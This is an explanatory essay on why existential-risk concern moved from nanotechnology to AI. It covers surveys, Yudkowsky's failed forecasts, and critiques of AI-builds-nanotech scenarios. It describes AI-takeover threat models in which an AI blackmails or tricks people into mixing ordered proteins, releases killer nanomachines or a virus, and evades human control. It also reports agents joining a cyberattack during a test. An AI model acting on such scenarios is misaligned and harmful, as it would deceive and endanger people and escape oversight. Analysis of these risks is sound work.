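The two technologies tied as the most likely cause of extinction, but the participants seem to have imagined different kinds of disaster. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for a smaller death toll gives a rough chance that a disaster of that size would kill everyone, although medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other. If nanotechnology weapons killed a million people, the chance that they would kill everyone was about 20 percent. For AI it was about 50 percent, and an AI that killed a billion people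 was almost certain to kill the rest. The participants also thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotechnology accident such as grey goo.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The survey was informal, and they did not state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, though some of these may have meant zero, which would make the medians too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried than most experts. The survey is therefore poor evidence for the size of either risk, but better evidence for how people who took both seriously compared them.

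Even a tie between nanotechnology and AI was probably a change, because in his rough 2002 ranking of sudden disasters Bostrom had put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. That ranking was one person's opinion, so the comparison is loose. In 2008, some participants wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI. Others still made the old case for a race and wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would control the technologies and could use them against other dangers.

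### Nanotechnology as a lesser priority

In June 2015 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a short review to help it decide whether the subject deserved more research. According to the review, there was no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. The staff relied mainly on published reviews and interviews and did not try to judge the technical arguments themselves.

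They discussed timing with five people: Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT who also advised Open Philanthropy. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a version advanced enough to be dangerous, or to change society, might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. The decade ended in 2025, but nobody had provided the investment, so the forecast was not proved wrong. The forecast Drexler gave Gore in 1992 had the same condition.

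Five people are too few to represent a field, and the staff chose them partly because they had already written about the subject. The review also found that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had little support for its earlier dismissal of molecular manufacturing. The Society had cited only the Drexler-Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and Whitesides's opinion. So Open Philanthropy had no good grounds for calling the technology either impossible or safe. It was also unsure whether faster progress would do more good than harm, and whether policy research could achieve much while experts disagreed about feasibility.

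In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, Bostrom still said that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase the risk of an existential catastrophe. He worried most about arms races and the deliberate release of replicators, and he also worried that nanotechnology would provide better computers and so bring powerful AI sooner. Nanotechnology takes up only a short passage at the end of the notes, though, and much of the rest is about making AI safe. In 2003 he had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, but by 2015 he wanted more people to work on AI safety and allowed that speeding up AI itself might increase the risk.

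Five years later, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that badly aligned AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology, but included it in a group of other human-made risks with a combined chance of one in fifty. These are one person's judgements, but the book was widely read among people who choose their careers or donations by comparing such risks.

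In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Hilton (2022) told readers of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that working on these risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But the organisation knew of fewer good opportunities in this area than in its top-priority problems, and the danger was less urgent because little money was going into developing the technology. Hilton drew heavily on the 2015 review, so his profile does not independently confirm it.

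### Why the concern moved

Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002 because of an argument about goals. This was five years before the earliest date in Drexler's testimony and ten years before the breakthrough in neural networks, so neither a missed nanotechnology date nor a successful AI system can have caused the change. AI later drew level with nanotechnology in the Oxford survey, even though only some of the early nanotechnology dates had passed. Drexler's 2007 was among them, but his later date of 2015 was still ahead, as was 2010, the year that Hall and Yudkowsky had given.

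Bostrom's 2003 paperclip example made the argument about goals easy to repeat, and that argument also applied to many more situations than the argument about nanotechnology. A person who feared nanotechnology had to believe that assemblers were possible, that they would come soon, and that people would use them as weapons. If a superintelligence was dangerous by default, it would be dangerous whether or not anyone built an assembler, so someone who had never heard of Drexler could take the argument seriously.

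The stalled nanotechnology programme explains why people worried less about nanotechnology, but not why they turned to AI rather than engineered pandemics, as some did. Doubts about feasibility also reduced concern about nanotechnology. *For FAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rates programmable replicators as less likely than human-level AI, and its writer could think of many objections to the first and very few to the second. The post compares building nanotechnology to making Lego models by shaking a box of bricks while blindfolded. That is a fair picture of self-assembly but not of mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would place each brick. Few readers would have known the difference, though, and Drexler and his supporters had no working machine to show them.

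AI began to produce such machines in 2012, when a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In the 1990s, many transhumanists had expected nanocomputers to supply the computing power for AI. Instead, researchers made great progress with existing chips and new ones that manufacturers could make by improving their usual methods. Each advance also had customers or investors who would pay for the next one, unlike the stages of Drexler's route.

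This probably explains most of the difference between the 2008 tie and Ord's 2020 estimates. AI's progress and the missed nanotechnology dates came in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate. Progress made the danger from AI seem close, but better image recognition would not have made many people think of extinction without the earlier argument, which gave them a reason to see such progress as dangerous.

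The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also helped shift concern to AI. Its founders had created it partly to get AI built before nanotechnology arrived, so it could drop that deadline and keep working on AI. A group founded to make assemblers safe would have found it much harder to change direction. Yudkowsky thought AI was the most important thing to work on in 1996 because it would bring the Singularity, in 1999 because it would prevent nanowar, and from about 2002 because it might kill everyone. A sceptic may suspect that he kept the conclusion and changed the reasons, but in 2002 he also stopped trying to build an AI quickly.

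### The dispute over the failed forecast

People were arguing about the forecasters' record before most of the predicted dates had passed. In the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on a blog critical of transhumanism, a reader who took the risks of AI seriously conceded that some AI enthusiasts had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". He also thought transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scepticism. He wanted people to use much wider ranges of dates, not to ignore AI, and his own estimates were already more cautious than most.

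The best-known version of the charge came in June 2022, two months after Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (not the journalist who criticised Drexler in 1990), replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more weight than the opinion of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He still wrote that AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

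Garfinkel's first example was the nanotechnology forecast. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone soon unless someone prevented it, and was now making a similar prediction about AI. He had thought hard about nanotechnology and was already active in the community that discussed it. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples because they were bad, that a full review would look better, and that it might be unfair to bring up something so old. He also thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something in the essay.

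Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been about twenty, and that few people would like to be judged by what they believed at that age. They also noted that he had disowned the work. He tells readers of his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. Some added that anyone could make a public figure look bad by choosing only failures, and that critics should discuss the present arguments about AI directly.

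Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky had reached this view after a lot of thought, planned his career around it and helped to found an organisation because of it, so it was not a casual opinion picked up from other people. Garfinkel had used old forecasts because nobody can yet check most recent ones. Disowning a forecast does not remove it from the record, though it may show that the forecaster has learned something. Garfinkel doubted that Yudkowsky had learned the relevant lesson, because in his essays about his mistakes Yudkowsky mostly explains why he took so long to worry about AI and says little about why his dates were wrong.

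Yudkowsky had brought up the 1999 forecast himself in a 2021 dialogue. He joked about his teenage self, who had predicted nanowar before 2015, and explained that in 1999 almost nobody he knew gave probability distributions for such things. This only partly excuses the forecast, because less than a year later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he gave a 95 percent range for nanotechnology. The range ended in 2020 and was much too narrow.

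Yudkowsky's youth does not excuse some of the other examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 2008, when he was 29, he expected a small team with little computing power to find a few key insights and suddenly produce an AI that could transform the world. AI has since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. His defenders think he may still be right about a sudden jump. His record cannot settle this part of the dispute because it is about the future of AI.

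### How much one failure should count

Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be a good judge, whose extreme warnings come true half the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings come true one time in twenty. The reader should then give his next warning a 27.5 percent chance of being right. One failed warning lowers the chance that he is a good judge from 50 to about 34 percent, and the chance that his next warning is right to about 20 percent. If the reader thinks there is only an even chance that a forecast made at twenty reveals anything about the same person at forty, the chance that the next warning is right is about 24 percent.

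With these invented numbers, the failure matters but leaves the question largely open. It should count more against claims of near-certainty, because someone whose 95 percent range missed is less credible when he says he is 99 percent sure. It should not change how much weight people give to other experts who worry about AI for their own reasons.

Around the end of 2025, a satirical forum post turned the charge into a joke by reviving the idea of rushing to build a friendly AI as a defence against grey goo. The writer assumed that the future could contain 10^52 lives and that a project had a one in 10^40 chance of saving them. On average the project would save 10^12 lives, so at $3,000 a life, donors should be willing to pay $3 quadrillion. On that basis, the writer asked for a million dollars a year. The post is a good parody of people who multiply a tiny, made-up probability by a huge number,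 but Yudkowsky did not argue that way in 1999. He thought extinction was more likely than not, so his mistake was to be too sure of a large probability.

Some critics make the milder claim that nanotechnology enthusiasts expected too much too soon and that AI could disappoint in the same way, though this is less likely. Comparing the technologies is probably more useful than comparing one man's forecasts.

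### How similar the two cases are

The arguments for worrying about nanotechnology and AI are similar. Both depend on a self-reinforcing process, either machines copying themselves or programs improving themselves. Proponents of both arguments expected change to come too fast for governments to react, and thought extinction was likely unless someone prepared in advance. Both warnings came at first from a small group of people who knew one another and were reasoning about machines that did not exist.

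More than thirty years after *Nanosystems*, nobody has built a machine that can make a copy of itself out of molecules. AI systems, by contrast, are widely used and keep improving, and companies have strong reasons to invest in them. Most chemists who looked at Drexler's assembler doubted it could work, whereas Garfinkel himself noted that many experts besides Yudkowsky were very concerned about AI.

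In 1999 Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010 and that people would then use it to destroy themselves. The first prediction was wrong, and the second hasn't been tested because there have been no assemblers to misuse. The forecast failed because the technology didn't arrive, so it can't be defended by pointing out, as people sometimes do, that extinction forecasts always look bad because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

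Warnings about AI can also go wrong at either step. The first step is the claim that the technology will arrive. There is far more evidence for this than there ever was in the case of nanotechnology, even though superintelligence did not appear in 2020, the date Yudkowsky called most realistic. The second step is the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default. The evidence for this is thinner because nobody has built one, but researchers can at least study weaker systems to find out whether they pursue goals that nobody intended. In 1999 nobody could do anything similar with a weak assembler.

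## Nanotechnology as something an AI would build, 2008 to 2026

The people who came to fear AI more than nanotechnology still included nanotechnology in their forecasts. In the 1990s they had worried that people would build assemblers before anyone finished an AI. In their newer account, the AI comes first and invents the assemblers.

A superintelligence would work out which molecules could assemble into a simple machine, then order them from existing laboratories, which already make proteins and DNA for customers they never meet. It would use that machine to build a better one, and repeat this until it could manufacture almost anything. Around 1999 Yudkowsky had written that 100 kilobytes of information from the future would be enough to produce nanotechnology overnight. Nobody could say where that information would come from, but a superintelligence might be able to calculate it.

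### Nanotechnology in a week

The best-known early version is in Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter that came out in a book in 2008. It has five steps:

1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, and designs DNA sequences whose proteins will do particular jobs.
2. It emails the sequences to companies that make such molecules to order. Some of them already promised results within 72 hours.
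3. It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that works in liquid and, like a ribosome, follows instructions. The AI might send these as sound, through a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. The crude machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

This is the route Drexler described in 1981, from soft protein machines to hard ones. Drexler had also suggested sending instructions as sound waves. He allowed about fifteen years for the route. Yudkowsky imagined it taking about a week, because he supposed that the AI would think a million times faster than a person, which would give it about 19,000 years of thinking time in a week.

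He called the goal "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the world at large scale and at the AI's own speed. Nanotechnology would provide this because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. He wrote that the scenario was only something he had thought of, and that an AI would look for another path if this one was blocked.

A week leaves almost no time for mistakes. If each failed design requires a new order and another 72 hours, a hundred failures would take 300 days. The AI would have to get nearly everything right on the first attempt, using only what people had already measured and what it could calculate.

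### The argument with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. They disagreed mainly about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Their posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), use nanotechnology as an easier case to start from.

Yudkowsky thought a nanotechnology group could become unusually independent of outside suppliers. He compared it with the team of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped to use better software to develop still better software. Engelbart's team had to buy its chips and electricity from other companies, so it could not improve them. A group with a nanofactory that can make solar cells and more nanofactories would not need to buy either.

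Yudkowsky no longer expected the first group with assemblers to rule or destroy the world. He thought a machine might make 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need a chip from outside, so several countries could approach full self-copying at about the same time. Whoever got there first would still have to design weapons. He also thought *Nanosystems* was too optimistic about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail visibly, immediately and without damaging anything else. In 1999 Yudkowsky had considered disaster almost certain once assemblers existed. Now he was willing to believe that development would be gradual and give nobody a sudden advantage, though he still expected someone to use nanocomputers to build a hostile AI by brute force.

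Hanson doubted that a nanofactory could be independent of the rest of the economy. He argued that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient colonies, factories and machines, although real producers depend more and more on the wider economy. Drexler's factory would have to handle its own quality control, waste and repairs, which would take far better AI than anyone had. This is a good objection to the idea that a nanofactory could make a human group self-sufficient, but a superintelligence could supply the AI that the factory needed.

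His point about size applies to both. In many industries a plant's output grows with its volume, but the cost of building and running it grows with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output then costs only four times as much, which halves the cost of each product. If molecular manufacturing also worked best in large, specialised plants, an AI would find it harder to build an industry in secret.

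Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could easily invent cover stories or pay bribes, and that a protein order would not alarm anyone. Hanson replied that taking over the world might need "more than a few mail-order proteins". Yudkowsky asked why it should, since ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. But a ribosome copies itself only with the help of a whole cell. The simplest cell that biologists had made by 2016 has 473 genes, so a few mail-order proteins would have to do far more than a few proteins do in nature. Hanson concluded that the story required an extreme degree of intelligence, because an AI that had only ordered some proteins would already know how to turn them into an industry stronger than everyone else's.

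### Diamondoid bacteria

In June 2022, *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, brought the scenario to a much larger audience. This version begins with the same emailed order and person with a beaker. The proteins then form a small factory that makes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The machines spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

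Yudkowsky called this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might well think of something better. In MIRI's later edition of *AGI Ruin*, he says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But a lower bound has to be certain to work. Drexler's calculations make the machines plausible, but the National Research Council could not tell in 2006 how fast or reliable they would be, and nobody has settled this since.

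Yudkowsky also used nanotechnology in the list to show how capable an AI must be before it can make the world safe. He thought that the first people to control a powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he did not recommend, was to use nanomachines to find and destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. An AI that can build such nanomachines is dangerous if its goals are wrong.

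The AI's developers could not train it by trial and error either, because a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive. They would have to train it on easier problems and hope that both its abilities and its good behaviour carried over. Yudkowsky did not expect the good behaviour to carry over with existing methods. In 1999 he had wanted a superintelligence to save people from nanotechnology, but in this example nanotechnology would save people from a second superintelligence, and he thought nobody could safely build the AI needed to make it.

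In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its main story, an AI called Sable spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer. Advanced molecular machines come only later, after people have lost most of their control. The book compares humanity to a weak chess player who can safely predict that a very strong program will win, but not which moves it will make.

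### Does AI takeover need nanotechnology?

The change of weapon in the 2025 book suggests that the case for AI takeover does not depend on nanotechnology, and the 2022 list supports this. Yudkowsky gives several examples of an AI too dangerous to get wrong. Some could build a nanosystem, with or without permission. Another could break into enough computers to build something more intelligent than itself, and another could manipulate people at will, neither of which requires building an assembler.

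A commenter on *For FAI* made the same point about Yudkowsky's earlier writing. As the commenter read it, the AI would invent some powerful technology or find a new use for an existing one. Nanotechnology was just one of about a dozen possibilities, so at least one of them would probably work. If each of twelve methods had an independent 10 percent chance of working, the probability that at least one would work is 72 percent. But the chances are not independent, because if slow laboratory work would delay one new weapon, it would probably delay most of the others.

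Nanotechnology affects how suddenly an AI could win. An AI that killed everyone with a virus would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. It would first need to build enough robots to replace them, and people might notice. Self-copying nanomachines could replace the whole economy quickly. The claim that everyone might drop dead in the same second therefore depends on something like nanotechnology much more than the claim that an AI could gradually take control does.

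Even an obedient AI could be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists nanotechnology with bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that very fast AI progress might bring. It treats these separately from AI takeover. If the AI stayed obedient, people would control the weapons, as in the older fears of nanowar.

### Waiting for the laboratory

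The most detailed criticism of the diamondoid scenario comes from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Titotal thought AI would speed up the research, but probably not by nearly as much as Yudkowsky supposed.

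An AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute. Laboratory work is slower because researchers have to order parts, wait for them to arrive, prepare samples and repair equipment. They spend much of the remaining time finding out why the last experiment failed. The reason may be something no theory would predict, such as a colleague who keeps contaminating the samples.

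How much this matters can be calculated. Suppose that the research would take people 60 years, and that a fraction *f* of this time is physical work that cannot go any faster. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people would need

60 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/1,000,000) years.

All the thinking takes about half an hour at most, so physical work takes up nearly all the time. The last column of the table assumes that the AI learns enough from each experiment to need only a tenth as many.

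| Physical work as a share of the 60 years | Time for the AI | Time with a tenth of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 7 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3 weeks | 2 days |

To finish in a week without running fewer experiments, the AI would need physical work to be only about 0.03 percent of the total. If it ran fewer experiments, or many at once, it might take months or a few years, which would still be extremely fast by human standards. The objection is therefore strong against Yudkowsky's one-week timeline but much weaker against the general idea that AI could bring nanotechnology early.

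Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. He did not expect it in days, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, hardware takes time to build, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The same speed-up would cut titotal's 60 years to six, though Amodei was not writing about assemblers.

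One reader replied to titotal that the real question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The reader gave them roughly a 50 percent chance of producing some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5 percent chance of producing one made of diamond-like material. Titotal answered that an AI working in secret would either have to work at the pace of people in a laboratory or wait for people to build an automated one, and building one would probably take more than a few years.

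The reader had not assumed secrecy. In the reader's scenario, the superintelligences had an obedient country to help them, so they could use people only for manual work and might have an automated laboratory within a year or two. Both admitted their numbers were guesses. Much of their disagreement was not about chemistry but about whether so many AIs would exist by 2030, cooperate with each other and have a whole country working for them.

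### What an AI could calculate

An AI could avoid many experiments if it could simulate them accurately. The equations that govern electrons are known but too hard to solve exactly except for very small systems. Chemists use approximations instead, but a high-quality calculation can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

Titotal illustrated the problem with a tool that the Nanofactory Collaboration had designed to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In the first simulations, the germanium version failed to leave the carbon on the surface four times out of five, and the silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation. Titotal found this hard to believe, because the carbon would have less energy if it stayed on the tool. Nobody had done the experiment that would show which simulation was right.

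In the Ottawa experiments on silicon, the calculated strengths of the carbon pair's bonds to the first tool and to the surface differed by only 0.029 electronvolts. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if it is within about 0.043 electronvolts of the true value, so even an accurate calculation might have been wrong about which bond was stronger.

With the redesigned tool, the difference was about ten times larger and the result was reliable. An AI could look for reactions like this, where a small error does not change the outcome, much as Drexler wanted engineers to choose proteins that fold predictably. A superintelligence might therefore get further with imperfect simulations than titotal expected, but it would still have to find such a reaction for every step.

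AI can also speed up the calculations. Models trained on large numbers of existing results estimate the forces between atoms thousands of times faster. In 2025 Meta and its partners released OMol25, a collection of more than 100 million calculations for training such models. But a model trained on approximate calculations will usually repeat their errors, so the faster simulations aren't necessarily more reliable.

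Some problems come from equipment and would not appear in the simulation. Moriarty told titotal that his group had spent ten months trying to work on diamond and got only a few blurred images. On silicon, the researchers could usually repair a misshapen microscope tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Years of theoretical work on the best tool for diamond had not helped them see its surface, and they gave up and switched to silicon.

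Titotal concluded in 2023 that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had been too hard. The Ottawa team has since done it on silicon, but it took years of laboratory work, which supports titotal's broader argument.

### If diamond does not work

The AI would not have to use diamond. Titotal gave at most a 10 percent chance that diamond-like nanofactories were possible even in principle, and the reader who replied gave about 80 percent. But both gave at least a 95 percent chance that some kind of self-copying machine could be more impressive than existing life.

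According to titotal, Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in a tweet in September 2021. In a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky said he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because people fixated on the lack of a known way to build diamond. Titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds too. Yudkowsky probably meant a machine with strong bonds where living things rely on weak attractions. He thought such machines could easily tear through cell membranes and white blood cells.

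As titotal pointed out, strong bonds make assembly harder, because a machine has to pick up parts and let them go, which is much easier with weak forces. Another reader added that diamond had been attractive because it was stiff. With softer materials, molecules would have to find each other by drifting about, each step would work only some of the time, and the machine would need a system for repairing and recycling its parts, which would make it a lot like a living cell. A commenter on *Grey goo is unlikely*, a 2023 post against non-biological nanobots, quotes Smalley's old claim that controlling a reaction takes something very much like an enzyme.

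If these critics are right, an AI might be limited to improved biology. That would probably rule out a factory that could build a rocket engine in a day, but an engineered germ might still be enough to kill most people. Titotal said in a reply that *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examined one proposed method and was never meant to refute AI risk as a whole.

### Proteins, enzymes and automated laboratories

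AI has made the most progress on the first of Yudkowsky's five steps. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Its developer, DeepMind, later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Other systems design new proteins. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion, which works much like an AI image generator. It starts with a random arrangement and gradually turns it into a plausible protein that meets the user's requirements, such as sticking to a particular target. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators.

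AlphaFold bore out Yudkowsky's prediction that AI could solve a problem many people considered hopeless, and it did so without being a superintelligence. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent about fifty years measuring. Nobody has a similar collection of working molecular machines for an AI to learn from.

Predicting a shape is also easier than designing a machine. A machine's parts have to move in the right order, and an enzyme has to hold its atoms in precise positions while bonds break and form. In 2025 Baker's group described new enzymes that could carry out a reaction with several steps, which earlier designs had often failed to complete. The researchers still had to make and test many candidates to find ones that worked.

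A recent claim about an enzyme system shows how hard it can be to say what an AI contributed to a discovery. Reuters reported the claim in September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then asked how much credit Claude deserved, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Even if Claude did most of the work, finding an enzyme system in nature is very different from designing a new machine.

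Laboratories that run themselves would help with titotal's bottleneck, and simple ones already exist. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, with AI choosing the recipes and interpreting the results. Other chemists checked the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials and that its software had often misidentified the products. The robots worked quickly, but interpreting the results was still the hard part.

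None of this is molecular manufacturing in Drexler's sense. Open Philanthropy excluded even folded DNA from atomically precise manufacturing, because folding DNA does not let anyone build large objects to order. A designed protein may have every atom in the right place, but a cell has to make it, and the protein cannot make anything else unless someone has designed it as a tool. Better protein design could provide the soft machines for the first stage of Drexler's route. Jones's question about how to get from soft machines to hard machines in a vacuum remains unanswered.

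Some work has gone into software for designing assemblers themselves. In 2024 Drexler launched MSEP.one, a free program from a team with experience making computer games. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), a blog post by someone who attended the launch, says the program is meant to encourage better designs for atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler now calls "generative nanotechnology". The program may add to the designs that he and Merkle began producing in the 1980s and 1990s, but more designs will not help much until someone can build them.

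### The forecasts in 2026

AI has come much further with the steps that need only a computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. So it is no longer hard to imagine an AI getting access to the Internet without permission and persuading a stranger to mix some vials.

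AI systems are also becoming useful researchers. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what it works on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Both questions were about AI, which an agent can test by running a program. An AI trying to build an assembler would need to be much better at research and would also have to wait for chemical experiments.

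Most nanotechnology forecasts have been pushed back or no longer give a date. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects that nanorobots will work inside the body and connect brains to computers in the 2030s. That is about ten years later than he forecast in 2005, though his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity haven't changed. The Nanofactory Collaboration originally planned for nanofactories to be on sale by 2030, after three earlier stages due by 2023. Titotal's guess of 60 years would put them in 2083 or later, but it assumes that AI doesn't greatly speed up the work.

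Drexler now seems reluctant to give a year. The money that might have tested his 2015 estimate went into AI instead.
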